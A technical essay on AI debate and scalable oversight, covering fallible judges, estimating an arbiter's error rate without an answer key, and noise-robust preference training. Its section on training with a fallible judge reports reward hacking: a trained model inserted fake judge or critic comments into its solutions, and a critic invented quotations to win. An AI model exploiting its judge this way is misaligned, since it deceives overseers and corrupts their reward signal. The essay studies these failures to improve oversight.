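Cliff must work out a strategy for the whole tree before the debate begins, which is difficult. Building the strategy one branch at a time might be easier, but the questions put to the human can overlap between branches, so Bob can't simply divide his allowance among them. Irving had no solution to this when he wrote the post.

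### Can anyone check ε?

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asks how anyone would set ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the questions in these debates have no ground truth to compare the human answers with.

Irving gives two replies. In some cases, a developer can get more accurate answers by putting more resources into each question, such as larger teams, more expertise and more time. If the developer also knows μ, which Irving concedes is hard, comparing these answers with the ordinary ones gives some information about ε. Alternatively, the developer can choose ε by what remains competitive, raising it until the system stops making progress on useful work, such as AI safety research, and then lowering it slightly.

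The first reply is reasonable for errors that come from haste or lack of knowledge, but it doesn't reveal errors that the expert team also makes. The next section covers other ways to estimate an arbiter's errors without an answer key.

The second reply gives the largest ε at which useful arguments still work. It doesn't measure people's actual error rate, which could be higher. Irving admits that this option "isn't amazing", though he expects developers to set several safety parameters this way.

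Dai also doubts that many useful arguments would survive. He imagines replacing the human with an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop, and a debate about one particular program. Only a tiny fraction of all questions bear on that program, so if μ covers all programs equally, Bob can overwrite every relevant answer and still stay within ε. Dai presents this as an analogy that may not carry over, and Irving's replies don't address it. Still, it shows why μ is hard to choose. A broad distribution lets Bob overwrite enough answers to defeat almost any specific argument, but a narrow one may leave out the questions on which the debaters will exploit the human.

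### How model judges perform

Experiments with real judges mostly test the verdict on a whole answer after a short debate, rather than on the small questions that end a long one. They can show whether debate makes a fallible judge more accurate, but not what ε would be for those small questions.

In early experiments, debate helped when the judge lacked information that the debaters had. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people judged answers about stories they could not read in full. They were right 84% of the time after debates between two people, compared with 74% after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Dishonest advisers deceived them 40% of the time. Later studies found smaller or no gains when the judge could see everything the debaters could.

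*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested that harder setting with programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In consultancy, the proposer defended its answer alone. In debate, a critic (the same strong model in a different role) also said whether it agreed and why. Neither side had to defend a position it considered false.

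The researchers scored each judge with macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect answers. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the answer itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked the answer, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
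| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, it lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points and left the false negative rate roughly unchanged. Reducing false positives is more useful than reducing false negatives on questions that a model usually gets wrong. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points because consultancy worked better.

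Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge must check the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two. Five pairings are too few to show which condition matters more.

In the successful pairings, the judge may well have checked the arguments, but its accuracy ended up within three points of the critic's. When these critics were wrong, they had usually approved a wrong answer, and a judge that follows them would approve it too. Finding out beforehand whether a critic is better than the judge also requires an answer key, at least for a sample of cases.

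### A fallible judge during training

Unlike those experiments, the one in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on the judge's verdicts. The model was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, the tasks were competition-style mathematics problems, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. The judge voted eight times on each answer. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and when there was a debate, Bob received the rest. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

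Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge. She began adding comments to her solutions that were made to look as if the judge or a critic had written them, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when the reward came from the answer key.

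The steadiness matters more than the two-point gain because a developer without ground truth can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, and therefore can't stop training at the best moment.

But Bob exploited the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also ruled out detailed explanations of subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge in training unless developers restrict them. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which Alice's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

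The problem got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict. Bob then invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply restored most of the lost accuracy. Replies made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, though their judges were never the target of training.

Arguing for the truth is apparently not always the easiest way to win. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured, and he improved only slowly. He learned to classify the solutions accurately when that was his task, so the obstacle was probably the judge.

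### How human judges perform

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 human judges in total. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

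Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among judges who questioned a single adviser. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the other.

The improvement is evidence that debate can correct people's mistakes, but the final accuracy is low. With 92 judges, 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have domain experts verify them, so some of the judges' apparent errors could be errors in the answer key.

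Combining several judges' verdicts and giving more weight to the confident judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. A jury might therefore reduce errors in judging debates, as long as its members don't make the same mistakes.

In a real debate, a judge may already know which answer the model prefers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied how knowing a model's answer affects people. They gave 106 people 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants stated their confidence in each option, saw GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received suggestions from the model about what to check.

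GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. The participants answered 74% correctly without the suggestions and 73% with them, so hours of research did no better than copying the model. Their confidence in its answer rose after the research even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Some explained that they had found nothing that contradicted the model. Domain experts who looked at the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of its suggestions would have helped a non-expert find the right answer.

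This main experiment didn't include debate, and a good opponent might have supplied the contradicting evidence that the participants failed to find. In a preliminary experiment, some people saw a one-turn debate that used the older GPT-3.5. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for people who only chatted with the model and 75% for the model alone. Recchia and colleagues did not test longer debates, so their results are little evidence of how well debate can work. The results do show that a person can investigate a question carefully and still become more confident in the wrong answer.

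### When a model stands in for the human judge

Training may involve far more debates than people can judge. Buhl and colleagues therefore allow for simulated human input, in which a model predicts the verdict a person would give. The model can predict this verdict incorrectly, which adds a second source of error to the person's own mistakes about the question.

Suppose people are wrong on 1% of leaf questions and the model mispredicts their verdict on 3%, independently. On yes-or-no questions, the model gives the wrong answer if exactly one of these errors occurs, which happens 0.01 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.99 = 3.9% of the time. The probability of at least one wrong answer among 20 leaves is 18% if people answer them and 55% if the model does. More human labels can reduce the model's 3% misprediction rate but not people's 1% error rate.

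Assuming independence is probably too optimistic here as well. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI systems often share weights, data and training methods, which can make their outputs more correlated than people's. A simulated judge built from a similar model could have the same blind spots as the debaters. It also answers immediately and as often as training requires, so the debaters get many more chances to find its weaknesses than with a human judge.

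Models may also respond to debate differently from people. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. None of these models had been trained to imitate human judges, so a model that had been might do better. But a developer would have to test it on debates rather than ordinary questions, preferably debates from late in training, when the debaters have had time to learn what persuades it.

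## Estimating the final arbiter's error rate without an answer key

Most of the formulas above need the final arbiter's error rate, and few developers have measured it. A developer with an answer key for the real cases could measure it directly, but wouldn't need the arbiter. Without a key, a developer can still learn something about the error rate by checking how often the arbiter agrees with other judges, planting cases with known answers, or having someone re-review a sample more carefully. All three methods assume that each question has one right answer, and they differ in their other assumptions.

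### Agreement among judges

Suppose the arbiter and two other judges answer the same yes-or-no questions. Each verdict scores +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. A judge's average score, a, is its accuracy minus its error rate, or 2 × accuracy − 1. We can't observe these scores without an answer key, but we can observe the product of two judges' scores. It is +1 when they agree, because they are then both right or both wrong, and −1 when they disagree. The average product, c, is therefore the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree.

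If the judges' errors are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages. With the arbiter as judge 1, that gives

c₁₂ = a₁a₂, c₁₃ = a₁a₃ and c₂₃ = a₂a₃.

Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ leaves a₁², so

a₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃).

Suppose the arbiter is right 90% of the time and the other two judges 80%, so their values of a are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. The arbiter agrees with each of the others on 74% of questions (c = 0.48), and the others agree with each other on 68% (c = 0.36). The formula gives a₁ = 0.8, or 90% accuracy, without an answer key.

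The estimation method stops working when judges share errors. In every row of the table, the arbiter's true accuracy is 90% and the other judges' is 80%.

| Who shares errors | c₁₂ | c₁₃ | c₂₃ | Arbiter's accuracy according to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 90% |
| The arbiter with each of the others | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 100% |
| The other two with each other | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 81% |

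In the middle row, each of the other judges repeats half of the arbiter's mistakes, so the arbiter and either judge are both wrong on 5% of questions, rather than the 2% expected if their errors were independent. That is enough to make the arbiter look perfect. All three judges agree on 64% of questions, the arbiter disagrees with the other two on 4%, and each of the others disagrees with the remaining two on 16%. A perfect arbiter with two independent judges who are each right 80% of the time would produce exactly the same percentages, so more questions would not reveal the problem.

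The last row may be closer to a human arbiter with two language models below. The models repeat each other's mistakes and the human doesn't, so the method counts some of the models' errors as the human's, and the estimate of the human's error rate is too high. If the human sees the models' verdicts first and tends to go along with them, the estimate is too low. A developer who doesn't know whether the models share more errors with each other or with the human can't tell which way the estimate is off.

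The square root also has a negative solution. Three judges with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 20% would agree as often as the three in the first row. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, rule out the negative solution by assuming that judges do better than chance. This assumption is usually safe for an arbiter's whole caseload, but less safe for a single kind of question that misleads people.

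### From three judges to Dawid-Skene

The formula assumes a judge is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs. Without that assumption, we have to estimate a TPR and an FPR for each judge. Two judges can produce four combinations of verdicts, whose shares add up to one, so the data give three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns (two rates per judge and the share of right outputs). Three judges give seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough if their errors are independent. Choi and colleagues point out that with only one noisy human label per output, the data generally can't determine the true accuracy.

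Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older one that is sometimes wrong. If they treat the older test as always correct, its mistakes count against the new test. Latent-class models instead treat the patient's true condition as unknown and estimate it together with the error rates of all the tests.

The best-known method for human judges dates from 1979, when the statisticians Dawid and Skene wanted to measure doctors' error rates without knowing the correct answers for their cases. It starts with a guess at each answer, such as the majority vote, and calculates how often each judge gives each label when the guessed answer is A, when it is B, and so on. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to judges who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

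Dawid-Skene estimates a table for each judge, with a row for every true answer and a column for every label, which takes a lot of data on longer scales. A table for a five-point scale has 25 entries, and Ahn (2026) notes in *AGORA* that a few hundred items leave only a few observations for each. Ahn's alternative uses the order of the ratings to describe each judge on a five-point scale with one reliability value and four thresholds. Ahn proves that Dawid-Skene needs several times as many items to be equally accurate, even when the assumptions of both methods hold. But both methods assume that judges' errors are independent once the true quality is known, so neither solves the problem in the table above.

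Sometimes a developer only wants to know which of several AI systems is best. Vossler and colleagues prove that a single imperfect judge is enough for this if its verdicts are right-or-wrong and its error rates are the same for every system. The share of outputs the judge accepts is FPR + J × θ, where θ is the share that are right, so a better system always gets a higher score as long as J is positive. Equal error rates are hard to meet, though, and one judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey was far more lenient with wrong answers from stronger models.

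With three or more score levels, even a perfectly consistent judge isn't enough to establish which system is better. Suppose a judge gives system A 10% ones, 80% twos and 10% threes, and system B 30% ones, 30% twos and 40% threes. B has the higher average, 2.1 against 2.0. But if the judge gives a two to half of the answers that deserve a one, the true averages are 1.8 for B and 1.9 for A. Without an answer key, even unlimited data would not settle which ranking is right. Vossler and colleagues suggest varying the assumptions about the judge to see whether the ranking changes. In their experiments, the rankings stayed the same on some benchmarks, such as GPQA (hard science questions), but changed on others, such as Omni-MATH (competition mathematics problems). The same check would work for an arbiter whose error rate can't be determined.

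### What disagreement proves

Disagreements between two judges set a minimum on their combined errors, even if those errors are not independent. If the judges disagree on d yes-or-no cases, exactly one of them is wrong each time, so they made at least d errors between them. Two engineers who disagree on 30 out of 200 functions made at least 30 errors between them, so at least one of them made 15 or more. The true total may be much higher, because the engineers agree when both are wrong, and the count misses those errors. The count also doesn't show which engineer made the errors.

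*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds alarms on this kind of reasoning. The user sets a minimum accuracy for every kind of answer, such as 50%. A program goes through every possible make-up of the answer key and works out how many answers of each kind each judge could have got right. The alarm goes off if at least one judge must fall below the minimum under every possible make-up.

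The demonstration uses 25 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark on which a judge can choose answer A, answer B or a tie. The benchmark's creators chose A five times, B ten times and a tie ten times. GPT-4 chose A four times, B 18 times and a tie three times. If the correct answer key contained eight ties, GPT-4 could have been right on at most three of them. The key could have 351 different totals of As, Bs and ties, and the program checks them all.

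Corrada-Emmanuel reports that these counts trigger the alarm at any required accuracy above 46%. That figure is too low. If the answer key contained six As, 15 Bs and four ties, the authors could have been right on five of the As, ten of the Bs and all four ties, and GPT-4 on four of the As, all 15 Bs and three of the ties. Both would be right at least two-thirds of the time on every kind of answer, so a correct program would not trigger the alarm at 50%. It would do so only above two-thirds, because no key lets both judges exceed that accuracy on every kind of answer.

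The corrected alarm is still valid, but it is less sensitive than the paper suggests. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human experts on only about 14% of the ties, and an alarm set at 50% would have missed that.

Shared errors are worse for this method than for the three-judge formula, because they leave nothing to detect. If all the judges give the same answer to every question, they could all be right. In his companion paper, Corrada-Emmanuel suggests including the official answer key as one more judge. A developer could do the same with the final arbiter's labels, which might show that the arbiter and the lower tiers can't all be as accurate as required. But an engineer who adopts the cheap judge's mistakes will disagree with it less often, so the minimum number of errors the method can establish will fall even as the actual number rises.

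The reasoning is probably most useful for checking reassuring statistics. MT-Bench's human experts agree with each other about 80% of the time, but if each comparison has a right answer, their average error rate is at least 10%.

### Seeded cases

A developer can measure an arbiter's errors more directly by mixing cases with known answers into the queue. For the coding assistant, the developer could take functions that have passed exhaustive tests, break half of them, and send the whole set to the engineer along with the real cases.

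*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used seeded cases to audit image benchmarks. Some benchmarks try to select hard images by keeping only those that existing classifiers get wrong. This can also select mislabeled images, because a correct answer counts as an error when the label is wrong. One volunteer checked the labels of 400 images from two such benchmarks, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard. Guo mixed in 30 control images on which two earlier teams of human relabellers had agreed, half of which had wrong labels. The volunteer judged 29 of the controls, called none of the 15 correct labels wrong, and accepted four of the 14 wrong ones.

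Let f_w be the share of correct labels that the annotator calls wrong, here 0%, and f_c the share of wrong labels that the annotator calls correct, here 29%. If a share p of all labels is wrong, the share that the annotator calls wrong is

observed = p × (1 − f_c) + (1 − p) × f_w.

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (observed − f_w) / (1 − f_w − f_c).

In the terms used so far, f_w is 1 − TPR, f_c is the FPR, and the denominator is the annotator's J, about 0.71. On the part of ImageNet-Hard that doesn't come from the original ImageNet collection, the volunteer called 41% of the labels wrong. The corrected figure is 0.41 / 0.71, or 57%. On ImageNet-A, the correction raises the share of wrong labels from 10% to 14%.

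Both rates come from very few controls. Guo's interval for the corrected share of 57% runs from 40% to 90%. Finding no errors on 15 correct labels doesn't show that f_w is zero, since an annotator who rejects 10% of correct labels would make no errors on 15 of them about one time in five. If f_w were 10%, the corrected share would fall to 50%. Measuring an f_c of about 29% to within five points would take roughly 320 wrongly labelled controls.

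A bigger sample doesn't help if the controls are easier than the real cases, and Guo's probably were. The volunteer reached a verdict on 29 of 30 controls, but on only 143 of the 200 images from that part of ImageNet-Hard. The controls were photographs on which two teams had agreed, while many of the real images were sketches or photographs of objects in odd positions. The corrected share would be 82% if the volunteer accepted half of the wrong labels on the real images, and an impossible figure above 100% if the volunteer accepted more than 59% of them.

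Guo also tested applying a correction from one set of images to another. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, checked labels as well, and Guo measured their error rates on several sets of ImageNet photographs. He used those rates to correct the models' verdicts on 323 images from ImageNet-Hard, where human relabelling put the share of wrong labels at 32.4%. With error rates from random photographs, the corrected estimate was also 32.4%, but with error rates from two sets of photographs that classifiers had got wrong, it was 5.8% and 14.1%. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that a classifier got wrong, so those two sets looked like the better match, and a developer without the true figure could easily have chosen one of them.

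On ImageNet-A, the models' corrected estimate of the share of wrong labels was between 0% and 3%, while the volunteer's uncorrected estimate was 10%. Together, the models caught only one of the 14 wrong labels the volunteer identified.

Seeds for a final arbiter should therefore come from the cases that reach it, which in a cascade are the hard ones. But the answers to those cases are also the most difficult to establish. Breaking a correct function avoids this problem because whoever broke it knows the answer, though a deliberate bug may be easier to spot than one a model produces naturally. If the arbiter's verdicts are used to train the model, the seeds also go out of date as the model's outputs change.

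Repeating a case takes less work than seeding one, because nobody has to know the answer. The volunteer saw 20 of the images twice and gave a verdict both times on 12 of them, and the two verdicts always matched. But the same person accepted 29% of the wrong labels among the controls. Repeats can detect random errors, but they usually miss systematic ones because the person makes the same error again.

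### Re-reviewing a random sample

The developer can avoid the resemblance problem by taking a random sample of the arbiter's verdicts on real cases and giving those cases to someone with more time or expertise who doesn't know the first verdict. In SynthAVE, a product dataset, one expert settled 1,416 disputed items. A careful second review of only 200 of them would have measured the expert's error rate to within about five percentage points, enough to tell whether it was closer to 10% or 30%.

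*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes a check of this kind on TikTok comments that crowdworkers had labelled as anti-immigrant or not. An expert relabelled 120 of the 1,200 reference items without seeing the crowd's labels and disagreed with the majority on 14. If the expert was right each time, the crowd's error rate was 11.7%. Eleven of the disagreements were on the 39 items where the crowdworkers had been split, and three were on the 81 where they had been unanimous. Reviewing only the split items would have taken about a third of the work but missed the three disagreements on unanimous items, which correspond to about 30 items in the full set.

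Reviewing only disagreements is common because it finds errors with little effort. Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, did this for statements about the minimum wage, which human annotators had labelled as arguments for it, arguments against it or neither. GPT-4o's labels differed from the annotators' on 31 of 200 statements. The researchers reread those 31 and decided that the model was right and the annotators wrong on 13, and that both were wrong on one.

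Crediting GPT-4o with the 13 raises its accuracy from 84.5% to 91%. Pietroń and colleagues call that conclusion premature, because the annotators may also have been wrong where the model agreed with them. GPT-4o and the annotators agreed on 169 statements, and the researchers reread only the 15 on which a second model, o3-mini, had disagreed. They suspect that shared mistakes are rare, since statements that produce agreement are probably easier. But if GPT-4o and the annotators were both wrong on 5% of the 169, the model's accuracy would be about 87%, and at 10% it would be about 82.5%, lower than before the review. The annotators' error rate is at least 7%, but this review doesn't establish a useful upper limit.

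There is some reason to expect models and annotators to share mistakes here. A follow-up with newer models, *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), found that 43% of the leading models' errors on the death penalty came from reading a neutral statement as opposition. An annotator with the same habit would give the same wrong labels, so nobody would reread the statements.

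Guo's image data suggest how many errors such a review can miss. Among ImageNet images with a wrong label, a typical classifier disagreed with the label on only 53%. Rechecking only the labels that one such classifier disagrees with would therefore miss nearly half of the wrong ones. If all 66 classifiers must disagree before a label is rechecked, about 61% of the selected images have a wrong label, compared with 11% of all images, but the selection includes only about a fifth of the wrong labels. These classifiers learned from ImageNet labels, so they may have learned some of the same mistakes.

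As models improve, a larger share of their disagreements with the arbiter are the arbiter's errors. If a model is wrong on 2% of questions and the arbiter on 6%, and their errors are independent, the arbiter is wrong in about three-quarters of the disagreements. People can settle a disagreement over a calculation by redoing it, but they would have no reason to redo one on which the model and the arbiter had made the same mistake.

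A developer can still sample disputed cases more heavily, as long as the sample includes some agreed cases and the estimate weights each group by its share of all cases. Suppose the arbiter agreed with the cheap judge on 800 cases and overruled it on 200. A reviewer checks 100 of each and finds three arbiter errors among the agreed cases and 25 among the disputed ones. The arbiter's error rate is then about 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 25%, or 7.4%. Pooling the two samples without weights would give 14%.

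The estimate's accuracy also depends on how the developer divides the sample. Choi and colleagues simulated audits that grouped GPT-5.5's exam answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 human labels, the typical error of the estimate was 2.5 points when each group's share of the labels matched its share of the answers, and 4.6 points when every group received the same number of labels.

*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark about reasoning errors, uses two language models to label each step of a piece of reasoning. Its human review includes a random 200 of the cases on which the models agreed. The two human annotators agreed with each other on more than 95% of error positions, and the researchers take this as a sign that agreement between the models is reliable. The rate at which the annotators overturned the models would be more informative.

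Even a thorough re-review contains errors. The two teams that relabelled ImageNet estimated that 11.1% and 15.7% of its labels were wrong, and they disagreed about whether the label was right on 14% of the images. By the counting argument above, the teams' average error rate is at least 7%, which is large compared with the share of wrong labels they were trying to measure. Wei Dai's question about how anyone would check the human error rate in Irving's proposal also applies here.

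### How the arbiter's errors reach the judges below

Developers also use the arbiter's labels to measure the cheaper judges, so its unknown error rate affects those measurements too. Typically, a developer compares a cheaper judge with human labels on a small sample, estimates its true and false positive rates, and uses them to correct the judge's verdicts on a much larger set. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns this procedure into a safety test. The test limits the probability of approving a model whose failure rate is above a chosen level, and it allows for the uncertainty from the small human sample, but it treats the human labels as ground truth.

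Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 25% and the model actually fails on 30% of tasks. The human accepts 95% of right outputs and half of the wrong ones, so they mark 81.5% of all outputs as right. If the human sample and the large set come from the same model, correcting the cheap judge's verdicts recovers the share that the human would have accepted. The model then appears to fail on 18.5% of tasks, and with enough data it will almost certainly pass the test.

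The damage is harder to predict when a developer reuses the calibration for a different model. For example, a cheap judge might have a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20, and an engineer a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10, with errors independent of the judge's. On a model that is right 80% of the time, the judge and the engineer both accept 68.8% of outputs, and the judge alone accepts another 7.2%. The engineer accepts 78% in total, so the judge's TPR measured against the engineer is 0.688 / 0.78, or 0.88, and its FPR is 0.072 / 0.22, or 0.33. This makes the judge look worse than it is, with a J of 0.55 instead of 0.70.

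Now the developer applies those rates to a weaker model that is right only 30% of the time. The judge accepts 41% of its outputs, so the corrected accuracy is (0.41 − 0.33) / 0.55, or about 15%. This estimate is about half the model's true accuracy because of the errors of an engineer with a J of 0.85.

Choi and colleagues show how to undo this if the developer knows the engineer's error rates. Let x be the share of outputs that are right and accepted by the judge, and y the share that are wrong and accepted by the judge. Then

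0.688 = 0.95x + 0.10y (the judge and the engineer both accept), and

0.072 = 0.05x + 0.90y (only the judge accepts).

The solution is x = 0.72 and y = 0.04. The engineer's acceptance rate gives the share of right outputs, (0.78 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.80. Dividing x by 0.80 and y by 0.20 gives the judge's true rates, 0.90 for right outputs and 0.20 for wrong ones.

Human errors multiply the variance of a corrected accuracy estimate by about 1/J², so an annotator with a J of 0.71, like Guo's volunteer, has to label about twice as many cases as a perfect one for the same precision. Uncertainty about the annotator's own error rates adds more variance, which only more seeds or more re-review would reduce, not more labels on ordinary cases.

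The correction also assumes that the judge and the human make independent errors. Suppose instead that the cheap judge keeps its rates of 0.90 and 0.20 but repeats every one of the engineer's mistakes. Measured against the engineer, it looks better than it is, with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.09. The correction moves these figures even further from the true rates, to a TPR of 0.98 and an impossible FPR of −0.11. When Guo corrected the two language models' error rates for the volunteer's mistakes, the rate at which they flagged correct labels also fell below zero, and he set it to zero. A developer who sees an impossible value can tell that the errors aren't independent, but if a judge repeats only some of the arbiter's mistakes, the corrected rates can look plausible and still be wrong.

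## Whether soft labels reduce the damage

A developer who doubts the final arbiter's verdicts can record a probability instead of a winner. Suppose the database stores 0.8 for answer A over answer B. Four of five arbiters may have preferred A, or one arbiter may have preferred A and claimed to be 80% sure. The developer might also have assumed that 20% of all labels are wrong and stored 0.8 for every recorded winner. Training uses the number the same way in each case, but the three methods provide different information about where the errors are.

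A vote share varies from pair to pair and shows which pairs divide people. Stated confidence also varies, but it helps only if the arbiter is less confident when wrong. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in a model's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. An assumed noise rate makes every label equally uncertain, so it can't identify the wrong ones.

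Developers can also produce a vote share by asking one model judge the same question several times. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that model judges score the same text inconsistently from run to run. Averaging the runs should therefore remove some random error, but it won't remove a mistake the model makes every time.

### Vote shares and single votes

Let u be the learned reward gap between A and B, and let σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) be the predicted probability that A wins. Training on a soft label q minimises

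−q × ln σ(u) − (1 − q) × ln σ(−u),

and the gradient of this loss is σ(u) − q. If q is 0.8 and the current prediction is 0.6, the gradient is −0.2, which raises the gap. Now suppose the developer trains on single votes instead, 80% of which favour A. The gradient is −0.4 for a vote for A and +0.6 for a vote for B, which again averages −0.2.

Training on vote shares leads the model to the same predictions as training on single votes, including any effect of the arbiters' random errors. Vote shares have lower variance, though: if arbiters choose one answer 80% of the time, a single vote has a variance of 0.16 and the average of five has a variance of 0.032. But five votes cost five times as much, and a developer who instead buys one vote on each of five different pairs reduces the noise by about as much while covering more questions. Repeated votes are mainly worth paying for when the developer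 wants to know which pairs people disagree on.

A majority vote discards how divided the arbiters were, because 3–2 and 5–0 produce the same label. It also exaggerates preferences. If 60% of people prefer A, the majority of five randomly chosen people favours A 68% of the time, and the learned gap is 0.77 instead of 0.41. This helps if the question has a right answer and the arbiters err independently, since five arbiters who are each right 90% of the time produce a majority that is right 99% of the time. If people simply have different tastes, the exaggeration hides the minority's preferences.

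### Two corrections for preference training

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, which leaves the developer with an assumed noise rate. The standard corrections modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which defines the gap as

u = β × [ln(π(A) / π₀(A)) − ln(π(B) / π₀(B))],

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β is a constant. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the gap is 0.14. When the label favours A, the loss is ℓ(u) = −ln σ(u). This keeps falling as u grows, so a model that sees the same label again and again is pushed towards an ever larger gap, even if the label is wrong.

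Label smoothing, known here as conservative DPO or cDPO, replaces the hard label with a soft one. If the developer assumes that a share r of the labels is wrong, the loss is

(1 − r) × ℓ(u) + r × ℓ(−u).

The gradient of the soft-label loss, σ(u) − (1 − r), reaches zero at u = ln((1 − r) / r), which is 2.20 when r is 0.1. A wrong label can then pull the gap u no further than 2.20 in the wrong direction, but the same limit applies to correct labels.

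Smoothing also doesn't undo the effect of random flips. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on randomly flipped labels is, on average, the same as training on smoothed ones. Smoothing labels that already contain flips therefore shrinks the gap a second time.

The debiased loss, rDPO, subtracts the expected effect of the flips:

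[(1 − r) × ℓ(u) − r × ℓ(−u)] / (1 − 2r).

Suppose the clean label favours A and the assumed rate is correct. The label stays intact with probability 1 − r and flips with probability r. In the average over both cases, ℓ(u) has weight [(1 − r)² − r²] / (1 − 2r) = 1 and the two ℓ(−u) terms cancel, leaving only the clean loss.

With r at 0.1, rDPO amounts to using a soft label of 1.125 for the recorded winner and −0.125 for the loser. These impossible probabilities cancel the shrinkage, but they are further apart than 1 and 0, so the variance that labels add to the model's updates rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2r)². That factor is about 1.6 at an assumed rate of 10% and 25 at 40%. Because σ(u) can never reach 1.125, rDPO also keeps pushing the model towards a label each time the model sees it. A model that memorises individual labels could therefore end up further in the wrong direction than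 with cDPO.

### When the assumed rate is wrong

The noise rate is hard to estimate without an answer key, so developers will often get it wrong. The table uses the earlier pair, on which 90% of people prefer A and 10% of labels flip. With unlimited clean labels, the gap would be 2.20. This matches cDPO's ceiling only because both calculations use 90%.

| Assumed noise rate | Gap with cDPO | Gap with rDPO |
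|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain DPO) | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 5% | 1.31 | 1.78 |
| 10% (correct) | 1.13 | 2.20 |
| 15% | 0.96 | 3.11 |
| 20% | 0.81 | no limit |

With cDPO, a higher assumed error rate only weakens the preference, and A stays ahead at any rate below 50%. With rDPO, a rate that is too low leaves some of the shrinkage in place, and one that is too high exaggerates the preference. B wins 18% of the recorded comparisons, so once the assumed rate reaches 18%, rDPO attributes all of B's wins to error. The model then learns to prefer A with certainty, even though one person in ten disagrees.

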